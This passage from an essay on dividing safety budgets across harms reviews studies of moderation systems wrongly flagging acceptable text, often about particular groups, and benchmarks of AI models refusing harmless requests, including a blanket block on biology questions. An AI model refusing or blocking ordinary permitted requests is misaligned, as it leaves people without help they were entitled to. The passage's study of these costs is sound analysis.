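So far the formula has counted only the good a content team does, but a team can also do harm by blocking text it should allow. Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, tested five automated systems: OpenAI's, Google's, Anthropic's, Llama Guard, and Perspective from Google's sister company Jigsaw. They used about 544,000 short texts, such as comments and tweets, and about 24,000 longer ones, mostly film and television plots.

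Three of the systems give yes-or-no answers. OpenAI's system and Llama Guard each flagged about 20 percent of the acceptable short texts, and Anthropic's system flagged about 60 percent. On the longer texts, the rates were 3 percent for OpenAI, 6 percent for Llama Guard and 8 percent for Anthropic.

Most of the systems wrongly flagged texts about at least one group at two or three times the overall rate, or gave them scores that were too high by a similar factor. Anthropic's system flagged about 25 percent of the acceptable longer texts about men. Systems tended to mistake texts about disability for self-harm, and texts about non-Christian religions for hate. Jigsaw had worked on this problem for years and did better, with a worst ratio of 1.58, so companies can reduce these errors by working on them.

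Some of the errors are debatable. Proebsting and colleagues counted a plot as acceptable if the film was rated PG-13 or milder, and many of the flagged plots involved shootings or other violence that a company might reasonably want to keep out of some products. The systems also date from about 2024. In tests from September 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5.1 refused only 0.34 percent of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in its consumer app. That test measured a chatbot's refusals rather than a moderation system's flags, and it left out the filters that Anthropic adds in its products.

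A company can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other, or it can build a better filter. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial services and found both patterns. On one set of long comments, the results were:

| Service | Acceptable comments flagged | Hateful comments missed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 58% | 2% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw) | 3% | 21% |
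| OpenAI | 17% | 26% |
| Amazon | 8% | 8% |

Google caught almost all the harmful content because it flagged so much, while Perspective flagged little and so missed a lot. Amazon caught more than OpenAI with fewer false flags, which changing a threshold can't achieve.

Work on catastrophic risk causes over-blocking too. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic and a narrower filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an August update cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Many of the people turned away before then were presumably asking about lab results or homework.

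Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a correlation of 0.84, and models most often refused harmless requests when the subject was hate or discrimination. But a high refusal rate doesn't prove that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models sets of nearly identical protein-design tasks that differed mainly in how dangerous the target was. Grok 4.20 was best at refusing the dangerous versions while helping with the safe ones, though it ranked seventh for refusals overall.

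Suppose each person on content also causes 0.1 units of harm by blocking legitimate material. The best size for the content team then falls from 26 people to 16, and the legal minimum of 40 makes the result about 5 percent worse than the best split, instead of 1 percent. The assumption is too pessimistic about staff who make filters more accurate, since they reduce this harm. A manager who wants more people for content should therefore explain whether they will block more material or make fewer mistakes.

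### Disputed weights

Nobody can prove that catastrophic risk deserves a weight of 4 and labor a weight of 1, but the company can calculate how much worse its division of the budget would be if its critics were right. If content and catastrophic risk should trade weights, the company's division is 3 percent worse than the best one under those new weights. If labor should have a weight of 3, the division is about 5 percent worse.

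Ignoring a harm completely is riskier. With nobody assigned to labor, the company loses only 1.4 percent if the right weight is 1, but 11 percent if it is 3. A small team therefore takes little from other work and protects the company if it has underestimated a harm, unless the work needs a larger team.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) reaches a similar result for a developer that divides its computing power among safety research, capability research and customers. In most of the cases Gan tested, the developer loses little by committing to fixed shares before it knows how productive safety research will be. The exception is safety research that also makes models more capable, because that changes how much the developer gives up by committing a given share.

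These calculations make it easier to act despite disagreement, but they don't determine whose weights should count. A moderator in Nairobi may have very different views from a shareholder in New York but, unlike the shareholder, has no vote at the annual meeting.

### Duties that come before the sum

Some people will rightly object that a company shouldn't trade the protection of children against anything. The company in the example can set aside the staff it needs for such duties before dividing the rest, as it did with the legal minimum. It can do the same for counseling for its data workers.

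Results are a better way to define a duty than headcount, because 40 people can do the wrong work. In long test conversations about child safety, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately 84 percent of the time without a system prompt (standing instructions from the company that runs the product) and 100 percent of the time with the instructions for Anthropic's consumer app. A company that buys the model and writes no such instructions could meet a staffing rule and still protect children less well.

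Too many fixed duties could occupy all 100 people. If all of those duties are essential, the company needs a bigger budget or fewer products.

### Rare disasters and the size of the budget

A disaster that could kill millions of people might deserve a weight of 40 instead of 4. Under the formula, 99 people would then work on catastrophic risk and one would cover the other three harms combined. The arithmetic behind this absurd-looking split is correct, so any problem must be in the inputs.

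One likely problem is how the weight values the work. It is supposed to measure what the company's staff can change, and the 99th person may have nothing useful to do, however terrible the disaster would be. Another is uncertainty about the weight. If the company can't tell whether the right weight is 4 or 40, choosing the wrong one means a 25 percent loss in either direction. A weight of about 8.6 limits the loss to 6 percent in both cases, and still puts 80 people on catastrophic risk while leaving about 20 for everything else.

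A grave enough danger is also a reason to enlarge the budget of 100, which the objection treats as fixed. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. How much spending on AI risk this justifies depends on how well the spending works, but in most of the paper's scenarios it is at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight.

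Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They reject arguments from the far future as a guide for democratic governments because those arguments would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today. Both papers are about how much society should spend on preventing catastrophes, and neither gives a reason to take the money from child safety. A company that bears only part of the damage will want to spend less than that.

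A developer could take resources from its products or its capability research instead. Gan compares the two by how much service customers lose. In the baseline case, customers lose less service if the computing power comes from capability research, provided that research uses more than about 64 percent of the developer's total. This holds even if customers could use all the computing power freed when the research is finished. According to one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of its computing costs were for uses other than serving paying customers. If that developer needs more computing power for safety, its capability research is the first source to consider.

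### Records that let others check

In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cyber safeguards by transferring people from "various teams". An outsider who wants to know what those people stopped doing needs better records. Every quarter, a company could write down:

- hours of work on each kind of harm, including contractors' hours, with shared tools listed separately
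- who moved between teams, and what work they left
- what each team asked for in people and computing power, and what it got
- computing power used for safety, and the total it is a share of
- the weights or other reasons behind the division, dated before the decision, with any written dissent
- the duties it treats as fixed, and test results that show whether it met them
- how much harmful material each filter missed and how much harmless material it blocked, including for different groups of people
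- every delayed release, and which test or repair caused the delay
- how many hours people spent reading disturbing material

The refused requests are the best evidence of crowding out, because they show what teams would have done with more resources. If the company starts refusing the weapons team's requests in the quarter when content moderation grows, someone should ask why. The total for computing power matters because OpenAI's 16 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent are shares of different things, so comparing them doesn't show which company does more.

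Developers of the most advanced models already need some of this information to meet the resource requirements in the EU's code of practice. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has a section on allocating resources, where a developer could publish a summary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission has also been able to request information from developers since August 2026. Details that would help an attacker could go to regulators or auditors in confidence.

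An outsider can estimate a company's real priorities from its staffing alone. Under square-root returns, the weight the company gives each area is proportional to the square root of the number of staff working on it. This doesn't work for a team that is exactly at its legal minimum, since the law may have set its size. For a company with 73 people on content, 18 on misuse, none on labor and 8 on catastrophic risk, the weights are roughly in the ratio 6, 3, 0 and 2. A regulator could then ask the board whether it really thinks that content matters three times as much as catastrophic risk and that labor doesn't matter at all.
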